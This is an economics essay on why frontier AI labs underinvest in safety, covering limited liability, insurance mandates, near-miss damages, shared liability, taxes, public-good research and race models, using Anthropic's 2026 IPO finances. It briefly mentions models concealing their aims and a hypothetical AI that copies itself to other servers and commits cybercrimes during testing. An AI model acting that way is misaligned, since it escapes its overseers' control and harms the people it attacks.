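A prospectus gives investors a similarly narrow view. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic wrote at length about the risks to its shareholders but said little about the risks to everyone else, and calls for a second prospectus to cover them. Better disclosure would tell the public more about those risks, but it wouldn't make a lab pay for the harm. Courts could do that, but only up to what the lab and its insurers can pay.

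## When the damage would exceed what the company can pay

The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1986 how a company's limited ability to pay weakens its incentive to prevent large disasters, which he called the judgment-proof problem. A company with $1 trillion loses all of it whether it does $5 trillion of damage or $50 trillion, so it has no financial reason to prevent the additional $45 trillion.

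### How the limit weakens the incentive

Suppose that a company always has to compensate its victims as far as it can. Its expected liability is

p(s) × min(H, A),

where p(s) is the probability of a disaster, as before, H is the harm, A is what the company has, and min means the smaller of the two. The best level of safety spending for the company satisfies

−p′(s) × min(H, A) = 1.

If the harm is smaller than A, the most the company can pay, the company counts all of it and spends as much on safety as would be best for society. If the harm is larger, the company spends as though it were only A. In the invented example, a lab with $1 trillion spends $4.6 billion a year on safety whether a catastrophe would cost $5 trillion or $50 trillion. The best amount for society is $7.8 billion a year in the first case and $12.4 billion in the second.

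Limited assets also make precautions slightly cheaper for the company, as Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, crediting the economist T. Randolph Beard. If a disaster takes everything the company has, it would also have taken any money the company had not spent on safety. This effect is small for rare catastrophes. With a 2 percent chance of disaster, a dollar of precautions still costs the company 98 cents on average.

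The type of liability matters more. The formula assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for harm however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, the company pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Suppose courts required the lab in the example to spend $7.8 billion. A lab with $1 trillion would rather spend $4.6 billion and face $2 billion of expected liability, for a total cost of $6.6 billion. A lab with more than about $1.84 trillion would comply, even if it couldn't pay for the whole catastrophe. But the courts would have to judge how much care was enough, which is hard for a technology this new.

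Trout reports that studies of environmental damage have found strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect, and that insurance requirements can help. The evidence comes from industries with many accidents to study, such as oil and gas drilling, and AI has no comparable record.

### Harm that a lab may never have to pay for

A lab may also avoid paying for harm even when it could afford to, as with the diffuse, delayed or untraceable harm that Bengio and colleagues describe. The same can happen when a criminal uses a model to attack someone, because a court may hold only the criminal responsible, and the criminal seldom has the money to pay.

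Some of these discounts weaken the lab's incentive even when the damage exceeds its assets, while others may have no effect. Suppose that only half the victims of the $5 trillion catastrophe sue. Their claims come to $2.5 trillion, which is still more than the lab's $1 trillion, so the lab's incentive doesn't change. Now suppose that they also have only an even chance of winning, and that the lab would pay seven years later. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, a dollar paid then costs the lab about half a dollar today. The expected cost of a catastrophe to the lab is then only about $250 billion in today's money. Its best level of safety spending falls from $4.6 billion to $1.8 billion, and the probability of catastrophe rises from 0.2 to 0.8 percent.

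No one could sue over a catastrophe that killed everyone. Liability could still reduce that risk indirectly by encouraging companies to work on preventing smaller catastrophes, since, as Trout points out, that work may also help prevent the largest ones.

### What Anthropic could pay in late 2026

In November 2026, Anthropic became the first major AI lab to list its shares, so its finances are unusually easy to see. Mowshowitz found $131 billion on hand in the prospectus. The listing and a simultaneous private share sale then raised $119.5 billion before expenses, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), for a total of about $250 billion, less whatever Anthropic has spent since. The company reported a loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, but much of it was a one-off charge, as Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic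 shares close 17% above IPO price*. Mowshowitz attributes about $80 billion of losses to an accounting revaluation that followed the rise in the company's value, so the reported loss doesn't mean that this money is gone.

Anthropic's market value was about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The table compares both figures with damages of various sizes. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) uses the hurricane and the pandemic as yardsticks.

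| Damages | Compared with $250 billion in cash | Compared with $1.75 trillion in market value |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 8% | 1% |
| $125 billion (Hurricane Katrina) | 50% | 7% |
| $1 trillion | 4 times | 57% |
| $5 trillion | 20 times | 2.9 times |
| $16 trillion (Covid-19 in the United States) | 64 times | 9 times |

In 2025, Trout thought a sudden $20 billion liability could plausibly bankrupt Anthropic, which was then worth about $60 billion. Anthropic could now pay that sum from its cash, and its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was only slightly less.

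Anthropic might also be able to pay for a disaster as costly as Hurricane Katrina, but it needs its cash for other things, including the roughly $800 billion of computing power it has promised to buy, by Mowshowitz's reading. *Anthropic’s $1.3 trillion debut buys time to pay down future AI bills* (Cirrone and Chu, 2026) reports that the money from the public offering covers only the first year of computing costs, and that the huge contracts that follow can't be cancelled. If Anthropic went bankrupt, its victims would have to share what was left with suppliers and other creditors.

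To pay $1 trillion, Anthropic would have to raise most of the money from investors, who would provide it only if they thought the company would be worth more than that afterwards. After a catastrophe, the company would probably lose customers and governments would probably restrict its products, so investors might well refuse.

No company could pay $5 trillion in damages. Apple, the most valuable listed company, was worth $5.1 trillion in November. It couldn't raise $5 trillion by selling shares, because nobody would pay full price for shares in a company that owed victims nearly as much as it was worth.

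A company's market value still affects its incentives, even if victims could never collect it. When a company goes bankrupt, its shareholders lose the value of their shares, including expected future profits, but nothing more. If the people who control a lab want to protect its share price, they may therefore count a loss of up to $1.75 trillion. In the invented example, they would then spend $5.7 billion on safety, $2.1 billion less than would be best for society, and the probability of catastrophe would be nearly three times as high as it would be at the best level of spending.

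This limit changes with the company's share price. Anthropic's shares rose from a low of $73.85 on November 25 to a close of $121.04 on December 3, according to 快科技's *Anthropic上演大反转* (2026). Based on the share count that ABC News' valuation implies, the company's value rose from about $1.3 trillion to $2.2 trillion. That increase would raise the best level of safety spending in the example by only about $1 billion. Outlets seem to count the shares differently, as 第一财经's *Anthropic涨超7% 股价创上市以来新高* (2026) gives a value of only $1.57 trillion on December 3, when the price was about $120.

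### What insurers could pay

Insurance could increase the money available to victims, but not by much for the largest catastrophes. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," may be able to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, as Nolan reports.

Trout's figures support this warning. The largest commercial policies for property damage and liability pay out a few billion dollars, and a company that combined several could get at most about $20 billion of cover. American insurers in this line of business have a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion, which also has to back all their other customers' policies. Labs' current policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure.

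Anthropic's insurance didn't fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Sellers (2026) also reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the company has given some uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit. These promises make Anthropic liable for more of the harm, but they don't increase what it can pay.

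### Whether developers already count their own deaths

The people who run a lab would die in an existential catastrophe along with everyone else, so they might seem to have enough incentive to prevent one. Some of them clearly take the danger seriously. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent.

AI developers who consider the risk to their own lives and wealth still leave out the harm to everyone else. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models a developer that suffers from an AI system's side effects exactly as much as any other person does. Suppose a user would pay $100 for the system, and each additional user does one cent of harm to each of a million people. The sale does $10,000 of harm in total, but the developer makes it because it earns $100 and suffers only one cent of the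 harm. A developer that shares the risk equally with everyone else would therefore still release products that do far more harm than good.

Wanting to survive gives founders some additional reason for caution, especially if other people own most of the company. Suppose that ten founders control the lab in the invented example and own a fifth of its shares. Each values their own life at $10 billion, a thousand times the figure that US agencies use, for a total of $100 billion. The founders pay only 20 cents of each dollar the lab spends on safety, so their lives affect the decision as much as a $500 billion loss to the company would. The lab therefore acts as if a catastrophe would cost it $1.5 trillion instead of $1 trillion. It spends $5.4 billion on safety instead of $4.6 billion, which lowers the risk by a third.

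That is an improvement, but a small one compared with what everyone else could lose. If the catastrophe in the example would kill all Americans, the loss would be about $3,300 trillion at the agencies' figure, and the best level of safety spending would be at least $20.8 billion.

Developers' fear for their own lives also does little to prevent catastrophes that most people would survive. A disaster that killed one person in a thousand would kill about 8 million people worldwide, but probably none of the ten founders. Founders may also accept a risk of dying because success would make them extremely rich or because they like to gamble.

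### Requiring labs to buy insurance

Insurance can make a lab pay in advance for harm that would exceed its assets. The insurer charges a yearly premium based on the expected damage. If the insurer can see how careful each lab is and charges safer labs less, a lab saves money by taking precautions. Labs won't buy enough of this insurance voluntarily, because much of it would cover damages they couldn't pay anyway, so the government would have to require it.

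Nuclear power is the main precedent. Under the Price–Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators must buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, all of them must contribute. Together these sources provide about $16 billion, and the law caps the operators' liability at roughly that amount. Victims of a moderately large accident can therefore expect to be paid, but the operators aren't liable for damage above the cap.

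Trout wants an insurance requirement that covers only catastrophic risks, and prefers a single specialised insurer that the labs own together. A lab couldn't meet the requirement with an insurer it alone owned, because it would still bear its own risk. A shared insurer could set minimum safety standards for rival labs that wouldn't adopt them on their own. It would also have reason to pay for safety research, because it would benefit from fewer accidents at every lab. Car insurers similarly fund an institute together that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in a crash.

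The main weakness is that the insurance would cover too little. In the invented example, adding $20 billion of insurance to the lab's $1 trillion raises the level of safety spending that is best for the lab by about $40 million a year, or less than 1 percent. Trout accepts that insurance would do little about the judgment-proof problem at the largest labs, and expects more benefit from the insurer's influence on competition and research.

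Trout also argues that the judgment-proof problem isn't the main reason labs take too little care. Trout guesses that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI wouldn't behave differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. That seems right, but it is weak evidence about the judgment-proof problem, because these sums are tiny compared with the trillions of dollars of harm that a lab could cause but never pay for.

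Insurers can also do their job badly. Trout cites critics who found that some insurers set premiums too low to win customers, or encouraged companies to complete checklists instead of reducing risk. Trout works for a company that insures AI, which stands to gain from such a requirement, although it didn't fund the research.

The government could cover the harm that private insurers can't, and charge labs a premium based on their risk. Trout describes this premium as effectively a tax, and the government could spend the revenue on safety. To set the premium, it would need a good estimate of each lab's risk.

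### Charging labs for near misses

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts should charge labs for catastrophes that almost happened. When an AI system causes minor harm in a way that could easily have been disastrous, the lab would pay for that harm plus punitive damages, which are damages beyond the victim's loss. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would use them to make labs pay in advance for harm that would be too large for them to pay for afterwards.

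Suppose the invented example has 100 near misses for every catastrophe. The lab can pay $1 trillion of the $5 trillion loss, which leaves $4 trillion unpaid. If a court charges it $40 billion for each near miss, the charges cover the unpaid $4 trillion on average, and the lab can afford each one. If its precautions reduce near misses and catastrophes by the same proportion, the lab will spend the $7.8 billion that is best for society. It would then expect a near miss about once every 25 years.

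Courts would find it very hard to set the right charge, because nobody has observed enough AI catastrophes to know how many near misses there are for each one. If there were really 1,000, the correct charge would be $4 billion, and a lab charged $40 billion would pay ten times too much. The US Supreme Court has also held that punitive damages should seldom be ten or more times the compensation for the actual harm. A $40 billion charge for $10 million of damage would be 4,000 times the compensation, so Weil's proposal would probably need new legislation to work at this scale.

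A lab could also reduce the charges without making a catastrophe less likely, either by hiding near misses or by preventing only the kinds of accident that people notice. And some catastrophes might happen without any near miss first.

### Making labs pay for each other's catastrophes

Friedman proposes that when a lab can't pay for a catastrophe, the other labs should pay the rest. American states similarly require insurers to contribute when one of them fails and leaves its customers with unpaid claims. Each lab's share would depend on how risky it was, according to a formula that might include its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

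This would make more money available to victims. Anthropic's value after its first day of trading, the $1.25 trillion valuation that OpenAI was most recently seeking, and the $1.95 trillion value of SpaceX, which owns xAI, add up to $4.95 trillion. But the labs couldn't raise that much cash. A catastrophe at one lab would probably make investors and regulators distrust all of them, so the others would lose value just when they had to pay.

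The effect on incentives is less direct. Suppose five labs have $1 trillion each, and one of them could cause a $5 trillion catastrophe. That lab would still lose only its own $1 trillion, so the level of safety spending that is best for it would still be $4.6 billion. But at that level, another dollar of its safety spending would reduce the other four labs' combined expected losses by $4. They would have good reason to demand better precautions, share their safety tools with it, or agree on common standards and outside audits. Friedman suggests an explicit exemption from antitrust law to make such agreements easier.

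Making labs help pay for a rival's catastrophe would work only if they could check each other's work and put pressure on a lab that falls short. But labs keep much of what they do secret, and a lab could use a safety complaint to slow down a competitor. The formula for what each lab owes would also need better measures of risk, because a lab that doubled its safety testing would have the same computing power, models and revenue as before, and so would owe just as much.

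The usual objection is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss. Friedman would limit it by making a lab pay everything it can before the other labs pay anything. Labs already pass losses on to the public, which is much less able than a rival lab to notice the danger.

### Taxing the expected harm

A tax equal to the harm a company does to others is the standard economic remedy for an externality. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this tax can fail when developers disagree with society about the danger. In their model, a developer can test an AI system on a limited number of users before deciding whether to release it to everyone.

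If the government taxes the harm after it happens, and the developer and society agree about the risk, the developer will make the best decisions for society. But a more optimistic developer expects to pay less tax, so it releases systems that society would rather keep off the market. A developer that is certain its system is harmless ignores the tax.

Underestimating the risk reduces safety spending much as a lack of money does. In the invented example, a lab that could pay the full $5 trillion but thought the risk was only a tenth of its true size would spend $3.2 billion on safety instead of $7.8 billion. If that lab had only $1 trillion, it would spend nothing on safety.

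The government could instead collect the tax in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm. This would deal with the judgment-proof problem, because the developer would pay a moderate sum every year instead of owing more than it could pay after a disaster. The developer's optimism would also matter less, but an optimistic developer would still run too large a test, because it would expect good results and a profitable release afterwards. To correct this, the government would have to know how optimistic each developer was. Developers could lower their taxes by pretending to be more worried than they are, and a single tax rate would be right only on average.

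Once the test results are in, the government can get the right decision by taxing away all the revenue from a harmful system and leaving a beneficial one untaxed. But a simple tax can't get every developer to run a test of the right size.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore prefer direct control. A regulator would either allow immediate release or allow only a test with a limited number of users, then approve or withdraw the system based on the results. In their model, this leads to the best outcome without anyone having to know what developers believe. Financial regulators already let companies try new products on small groups of customers, starting with Britain's Financial Conduct Authority in 2015. Governments have used similar pilot programmes for driverless cars.

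The regulator still has to judge the danger correctly, and Friedman argues that regulators know less about AI than the labs do and can't keep up with them. In the model, a test with fewer users does less harm, but limited tests of frontier AI may be less safe than that. Trout gives the example of an AI system that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Limiting users wouldn't prevent that. The lab would need better precautions before the test began, but developers in the model can't choose how much to spend on safety, only how many people may use their system.

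## Safety research that rivals can use without paying

Even a lab that could pay for every catastrophe it caused would have too little financial reason to fund safety research. If it finds and publishes a way to stop models from concealing their aims, its rivals can use the method to make their own models safer. The lab pays for all the research but gains little from the protection it gives other labs and the people their models might harm.

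In economics, a public good is something, like clean air, that one person can use without leaving less for others and that nobody can stop others from using. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, warn that companies and countries may spend too little on AI safety because each can benefit from what the others spend. They point out that the inputs to safety research are not public goods, since two labs can't use the same chip or employ the same researcher at once. The knowledge the research produces is much closer to a public good.

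### Why knowledge is hard to sell

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, by the economist Kenneth Arrow (1962), gave the classic explanation of why companies do too little research. Copying information costs almost nothing, so society gains most when everyone who can use a discovery gets it free. But a company that gives its discoveries away earns nothing from them. If it charges for them or keeps them secret, some people who could have benefited go without.

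Charging for a discovery is also difficult. Buyers can't tell what it is worth until they know what it is, and by then they have no need to pay. Anyone who does buy it can pass it on cheaply. Patents solve only part of this problem, because using an invention usually reveals something about it and employees take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Arrow imagines a company that discovers, after elaborate tests, that a certain metal resists heat. The company might be able to charge manufacturers who use the metal for its heat resistance, but it could hardly charge a researcher who hears of the result and tests similar metals.

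Arrow expected the shortage to be worst in basic research, because its results are mainly useful for further research. Trout argues that some safety research has the same problem. Refining an established training method is fairly routine, but many experts think that more capable systems will need new approaches, such as designs that developers can mathematically prove are safe. A lab would have to pay for that work years before knowing whether it would succeed, and might then struggle to keep the results from competitors.

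### Adding up everyone's benefit

Paul Samuelson worked out in 1954 how much of a public good is best for society. Everyone can benefit from the same piece of published research, so its value is the sum of what it is worth to each of them, whereas the value of a loaf of bread is only what it is worth to the person who eats it. The best level of spending on research follows the same rule as for a single lab, but counts the benefits to everyone.

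Let S be total spending on published safety research, p(S) the probability of a catastrophe at each lab, and L₁, L₂ and so on the losses that different people and companies would bear. Samuelson's condition then becomes

−p′(S) × (L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ) = 1.

Suppose the invented example has four equal labs instead of one. Each could cause a separate $5 trillion catastrophe, in which it would lose $1 trillion itself. The labs publish all their safety research, and all four can use it equally well. If together they spend S billion dollars a year on this research, the probability of a catastrophe at each lab is 2% × e^(−S/2).

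| Losses counted | Best total spending a year | Probability at each lab | Expected loss to everyone | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion (one lab's own loss) | $4.6 billion | 0.2% | $40 billion | $44.6 billion |
| $4 trillion (all four labs' own losses) | $7.4 billion | 0.05% | $10 billion | $17.4 billion |
| $5 trillion (all the harm one lab could do) | $7.8 billion | 0.04% | $8 billion | $15.8 billion |
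| $20 trillion (all the harm four labs could do) | $10.6 billion | 0.01% | $2 billion | $12.6 billion |

If each lab protects only its own $1 trillion, the four of them spend $4.6 billion in total. An agreement to share the cost of research would raise this to $7.4 billion. Making every lab pay for all the harm it causes would instead raise it to $7.8 billion, but each lab would still ignore the protection its research gives to the other labs' potential victims. The labs would spend the full $10.6 billion only if they shared the cost and also paid for all the harm they cause.

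### How labs cut back when a rival publishes

If one lab publishes $3 billion worth of research, the others get that protection free, and each would want only $1.6 billion more. If the first lab spends $4.6 billion, the others spend nothing. Economists call this free-riding, which means benefiting from something without helping to pay for it.

The lab with the most to lose may end up paying for the safety research that every lab uses. If one lab in the example counted $2 trillion and the others still counted $1 trillion, the first lab would spend $6.0 billion and the others would spend nothing. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that a powerful country might similarly pay for AI safety out of self-interest, whatever other countries did.

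Free-riding doesn't make the labs in the example more dangerous than they would be if they kept their research secret. With secrecy, each lab would have to spend $4.6 billion to reach the same 0.2 percent risk, for a total of $18.4 billion. Publishing saves them $13.8 billion a year of duplicated work, but they have no financial reason to spend any of the savings on lowering the risk further.

The example assumes that a rival's research replaces a lab's own, but published research could instead make a lab's own safety work more productive. Suppose a new method doubles the effect of each dollar a lab spends on safety. A lab working alone that counts $1 trillion would cut its spending from $4.6 billion to $3.0 billion, but its risk would still fall by half. A lab that counts only $150 billion would raise its spending from $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion, because more precautions would be worth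 their cost. Labs may also use part of the gain to go faster, as in the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026).

### What studies of other research have found

Economists have measured how much of the value of research goes to people who didn't pay for it. This is hard mainly because one company's research can help another by giving it ideas but also hurt it by taking its customers. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the two effects for American companies. They treated companies as close in technology if they held patents in the same fields, and as close competitors if they sold in the same industries. They used changes in federal and state tax breaks for research to distinguish cause from coincidence, and found that the return to society was at least twice the return to the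 company that paid.

Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, repeated the analysis with 1,985 companies and data up to 2015. They estimated that an additional dollar of research returns 57.7 percent to society and 13.6 percent to the company doing it. In the invented example, a lab that counts only a quarter of the benefit spends up to $2.8 billion less.

William Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, studied how much of the gain from new technology goes to innovators as profit and how much goes to customers through lower prices. He concluded that innovators in American business outside farming keep only a tiny fraction. In a 2004 version of the work, he estimated it at about 2.2 percent for 1948 to 2001.

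These figures differ partly because they measure different things. Nordhaus looked at the total gain from decades of innovation, while Lucking and colleagues estimated the return on one more dollar of company research. Neither study measures safety research separately. The gap between what society gains and what the developer earns could be larger there, because a lab can sell a new product but isn't paid for preventing a disaster that would have harmed strangers.

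Lucking and colleagues also found evidence against simple free-riding. Companies spent more on research, relative to their sales, when others in the same technical fields did more research. The others' discoveries may have given them new things to work on, or they may all have been responding to the same opportunities. Shared opportunities seem to partly explain a related result, that companies are worth more when others in their fields do more research. That estimate fell by two thirds when Lucking and colleagues used tax changes to isolate cause and effect. The dollar-for-dollar cuts in the example are therefore best seen as an extreme case.

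### Which kinds of safety work spread

Labs can share some safety work much more easily than the rest.

| Safety work | What rivals can use | What each lab must still pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Published training methods | The method | Applying it to its own models |
| Shared tests and incident reports | The tests and the lessons | Running the tests and fixing the faults |
| Monitoring a lab's own models | Designs and software, if the lab shares them | Computing power, and staff to investigate alerts |
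| Security of a lab's own systems | Some general advice | Nearly everything |

Free-riding is most serious for work near the top of the table. If all safety work were like security, each lab in the example would spend $4.6 billion on its own protection, or 59 percent of the $7.8 billion that would be best for society. If all of it were like published methods, the four labs together would spend only 43 percent of the best amount. Labs also have a strong commercial reason to pay for security, because a thief could give a stolen model to a competitor.

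A group of labs can share information among themselves without making it public. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement of this kind in March 2025. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) notes that few details of how it works are public. A group that excludes labs which contribute nothing gives its members a reason to contribute. But the excluded labs may keep making mistakes that the members already know how to avoid.

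Felstead favours closer cooperation between pairs of labs, including joint tests and reports of near misses. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each tested the other's models for signs of misalignment. Another lab's researchers may notice problems that a model's developers have overlooked. But labs fear that working together could break antitrust law, especially if they agree to delay products or exchange commercially sensitive information. In 2024 Anthropic asked American regulators to explain what kinds of safety cooperation the law allows. Felstead argues that this fear can discourage useful cooperation even if it is mistaken.

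### Two methods that other labs took up

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2017. People say which of two outputs they prefer, a separate model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the AI system to produce outputs that this model rates highly. Trout reports that companies have refined the method extensively and that it remains central to the most advanced systems. *Perspectives on the Social Impacts of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2023) classifies RLHF as part of reward learning, a branch of safety research aimed at making systems do what their developers intend.

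Anthropic published a related method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). The model criticises and revises its own answers using a short list of written principles, and AI-generated comparisons then replace people's judgments about which answers are harmful. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Google researchers reported in 2023 that having an ordinary language model choose between answers worked about as well as using human judges for summaries and dialogue.

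This shows that a rival's researchers were working on similar ideas within a year, but it doesn't show that Google used the method in its products. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) calls it regrettable that Constitutional AI never became an industry standard, and finds that companies increasingly treat their methods as trade secrets.

Both methods are also commercially useful. RLHF makes chatbots more helpful, and Constitutional AI reduces the need to pay people to judge answers. A rival could want either one without caring about safety, so their spread is weak evidence that labs would adopt a method that made models safer but slower or more expensive.

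Methods like these can also create new dangers. Anthropic's researchers warned that Constitutional AI would make it easier to train harmful systems, and that developers who needed less human feedback might release models that people had not tested thoroughly. Blomquist and colleagues see this overlap between safety and capability as a reason governments may hesitate to share safety research with other countries.

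### Why labs publish anyway

A lab can benefit when its research prevents a rival's accident. Trout warns that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident at an American nuclear plant, could devastate the industry. Suppose that a catastrophe at any rival would cost each lab in the example $200 billion. Each lab would then count $1.6 trillion in potential losses instead of $1 trillion, and would want total spending of $5.5 billion instead of $4.6 billion. But a smaller accident might help the more careful lab, because the rival's unhappy customers could switch to it. That lab would then have a reason to keep its methods secret.

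Publishing can also help a lab hire researchers who want others in their field to see their work. It lets outsiders check some of the lab's claims about safety, which may win the trust of customers and governments.

These benefits may be enough to make a lab publish research it has already done, since publishing costs little by comparison, but they are much less likely to make it fund enough research. Suppose each dollar of published research brings the lab 10 cents' worth of easier hiring and greater trust. The lab would gladly publish, but the total it would want spent would rise only from $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion. If it also counted the $200 billion loss from a rival's catastrophe, that total would rise to $5.8 billion. Easier hiring and greater trust would have to be worth 95 cents per dollar of research to raise spending to $10.6 billion on their own.

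Safety research can also improve a lab's own products. Trout expects that a company that stopped its models from making things up would gain a large competitive advantage, which gives companies a good reason to fund the research but just as good a reason not to publish the solution.

The commercial benefits also influence what labs study. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that companies' reports on risk focus on deliberate misuse and neglect harm from ordinary, profitable uses. A lab gains little trust by publishing evidence that its product hurts people, and those people could use the evidence to sue.

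Trout cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning experts said safety research should have higher priority. The survey doesn't show how much of the shortage they see comes from free-riding, since they might have given the same answer because they thought labs were racing or underestimating the danger.

### Who could pay for the missing research

Arrow concluded that society would get enough research only if governments or other non-profit organisations funded it. At the time, universities, governments and private individuals already did most basic research.

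Grants can fail to reduce risk if labs respond by cutting their own budgets. If a foundation in the example paid for $3 billion of published research, the labs would reduce their spending from $4.6 billion to $1.6 billion and the risk would stay the same. The foundation would do better to refund half of what the labs spent on published safety research. For the same $3 billion, the labs' total spending would rise to $6.0 billion, including the refunded half, and the risk at each lab would fall from 0.2 to 0.1 percent. The foundation would have to check what it was paying for, because the labs would be tempted to describe ordinary product work as safety research.

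Grants are more useful when they pay for work that labs wouldn't otherwise do, such as basic research or studies of harm from their own products. Arrow suggested that industry, government and philanthropists could finance independent research institutes, and that funders could give contracts directly to talented individuals. Labs now jointly fund research by outsiders through the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, for example.

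## How a race to be first lowers safety effort

In a race to be first, a lab that puts time and computing power into safety lowers its chance of winning, so it loses more than the money it spends. Grants can pay for safety research that labs would neglect, but they can't replace the time a lab needs to apply that research.

Suppose that the lab in the invented example is competing for a market worth $500 billion in profit, and that each extra $1 billion of safety spending slows it enough to lower its chance of winning by 0.2 percentage points. That lost chance is worth $1 billion, so each dollar of safety now costs the lab $2. If the lab counts $1 trillion of the harm from a catastrophe, its condition becomes

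10 × e^(−s/2) = 2.

The lab's best level of safety spending falls from $4.6 billion a year to $3.2 billion, and the probability of catastrophe doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 percent. A bigger prize lowers spending and raises the risk further. If each dollar of safety spending cost the lab $5, the probability of catastrophe would be 1 percent, and at $10 the lab would spend nothing on safety.

Cutting safety spending helps a lab win only if its rivals don't do the same. Suppose two equal labs both cut their safety spending from $4.6 billion to $3.2 billion a year. Each saves $1.4 billion a year, but its own expected loss from causing a catastrophe rises from $2 billion to $4 billion, and its chance of winning is still one half. Both labs are worse off, and the expected harm to society from each rises by $10 billion. Neither can solve the problem alone, because a lab that restored its spending would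 fall behind.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would prefer a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

The race to be first is a separate problem from labs ignoring the harm they do to others, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* estimates the two effects separately. In most models of AI races, fear of losing can make labs less careful. The models differ on whether a third competitor makes a race more dangerous, and even on whether greater danger would make any lab slow down.

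### A race decided by skill and shortcuts

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes an early model of such a race. Each of n labs has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precaution q, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). A lab's score is its skill minus its q, and the lab with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The AI works as intended with probability equal to that lab's q, and otherwise causes a disaster.

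A lab values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − r, and a disaster at 0. Here r measures how much the lab minds losing, from 0 if it doesn't care who wins to 1 if it finds losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no lab knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. If a lab lowers its precautions by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth r × q to it. But if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n, its AI is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster. The gain and the cost are equal when

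q = μ / (r × n).

If this formula gives more than 1, the labs take every precaution. Otherwise, they take fewer precautions when there are more labs or when they care more about losing. They take more precautions when μ is large, because skipping precautions then seldom changes who wins.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when labs know their own skill, and when they know everyone's. The table applies their formulas to labs that find losing as bad as a disaster (r = 1), with μ = 4, which means the range of skill is four times what a lab could gain by dropping all its precautions.

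| What each lab knows | Probability of disaster with two labs | With five labs |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own skill | 8% | 33% |
| Everyone's skill | 23% | 45% |

The race is more dangerous when labs know one another's skill. A leader that knows it is far ahead can take every precaution and still win, but one that knows it is only slightly ahead has to drop most precautions to stay in front. The danger falls when labs are less hostile to one another. If losing were only half as bad as a disaster, the 45 percent in the table would fall to 27 percent. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that labs could reduce hostility by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging their projects.

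Adding labs usually makes the race more dangerous too, but not when each lab knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal (μ = 10). The probability of disaster then falls from 1.3 percent with two labs to 0.5 percent with five, because only unskilled labs take risks and the winner is less likely to be unskilled when five labs compete.

### More competitors can raise or lower the risk

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found that two competitors are the most dangerous number and that adding more makes a race safer. In this model, each of N labs chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. A looser technology is stronger, but somewhere there is a threshold, unknown to everyone, beyond which it causes a catastrophe for all the labs. The loosest lab determines whether that happens. If it doesn't, lab i wins the prize with probability

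xᵢ^α / (x₁^α + x₂^α + … + x_N^α),

where x is the looseness of each lab's technology and α measures how much a stronger technology improves the chance of winning.

A lab that is stricter than its loosest rival lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. All the labs therefore end up equally loose, at the level set by the lab that most wants to win. The next table uses Polborn's formula for labs that value the prize at only a tenth of what they would lose in a catastrophe. It shows the safest equilibrium, where an equilibrium is an outcome in which no lab would gain by changing its own choice. It is also always an equilibrium for every lab to drop all restraint.

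| Number of labs | Probability of catastrophe if strength matters moderately (α = 3) | If strength matters greatly (α = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

A single developer would take no risk at all, since it would win anyway.

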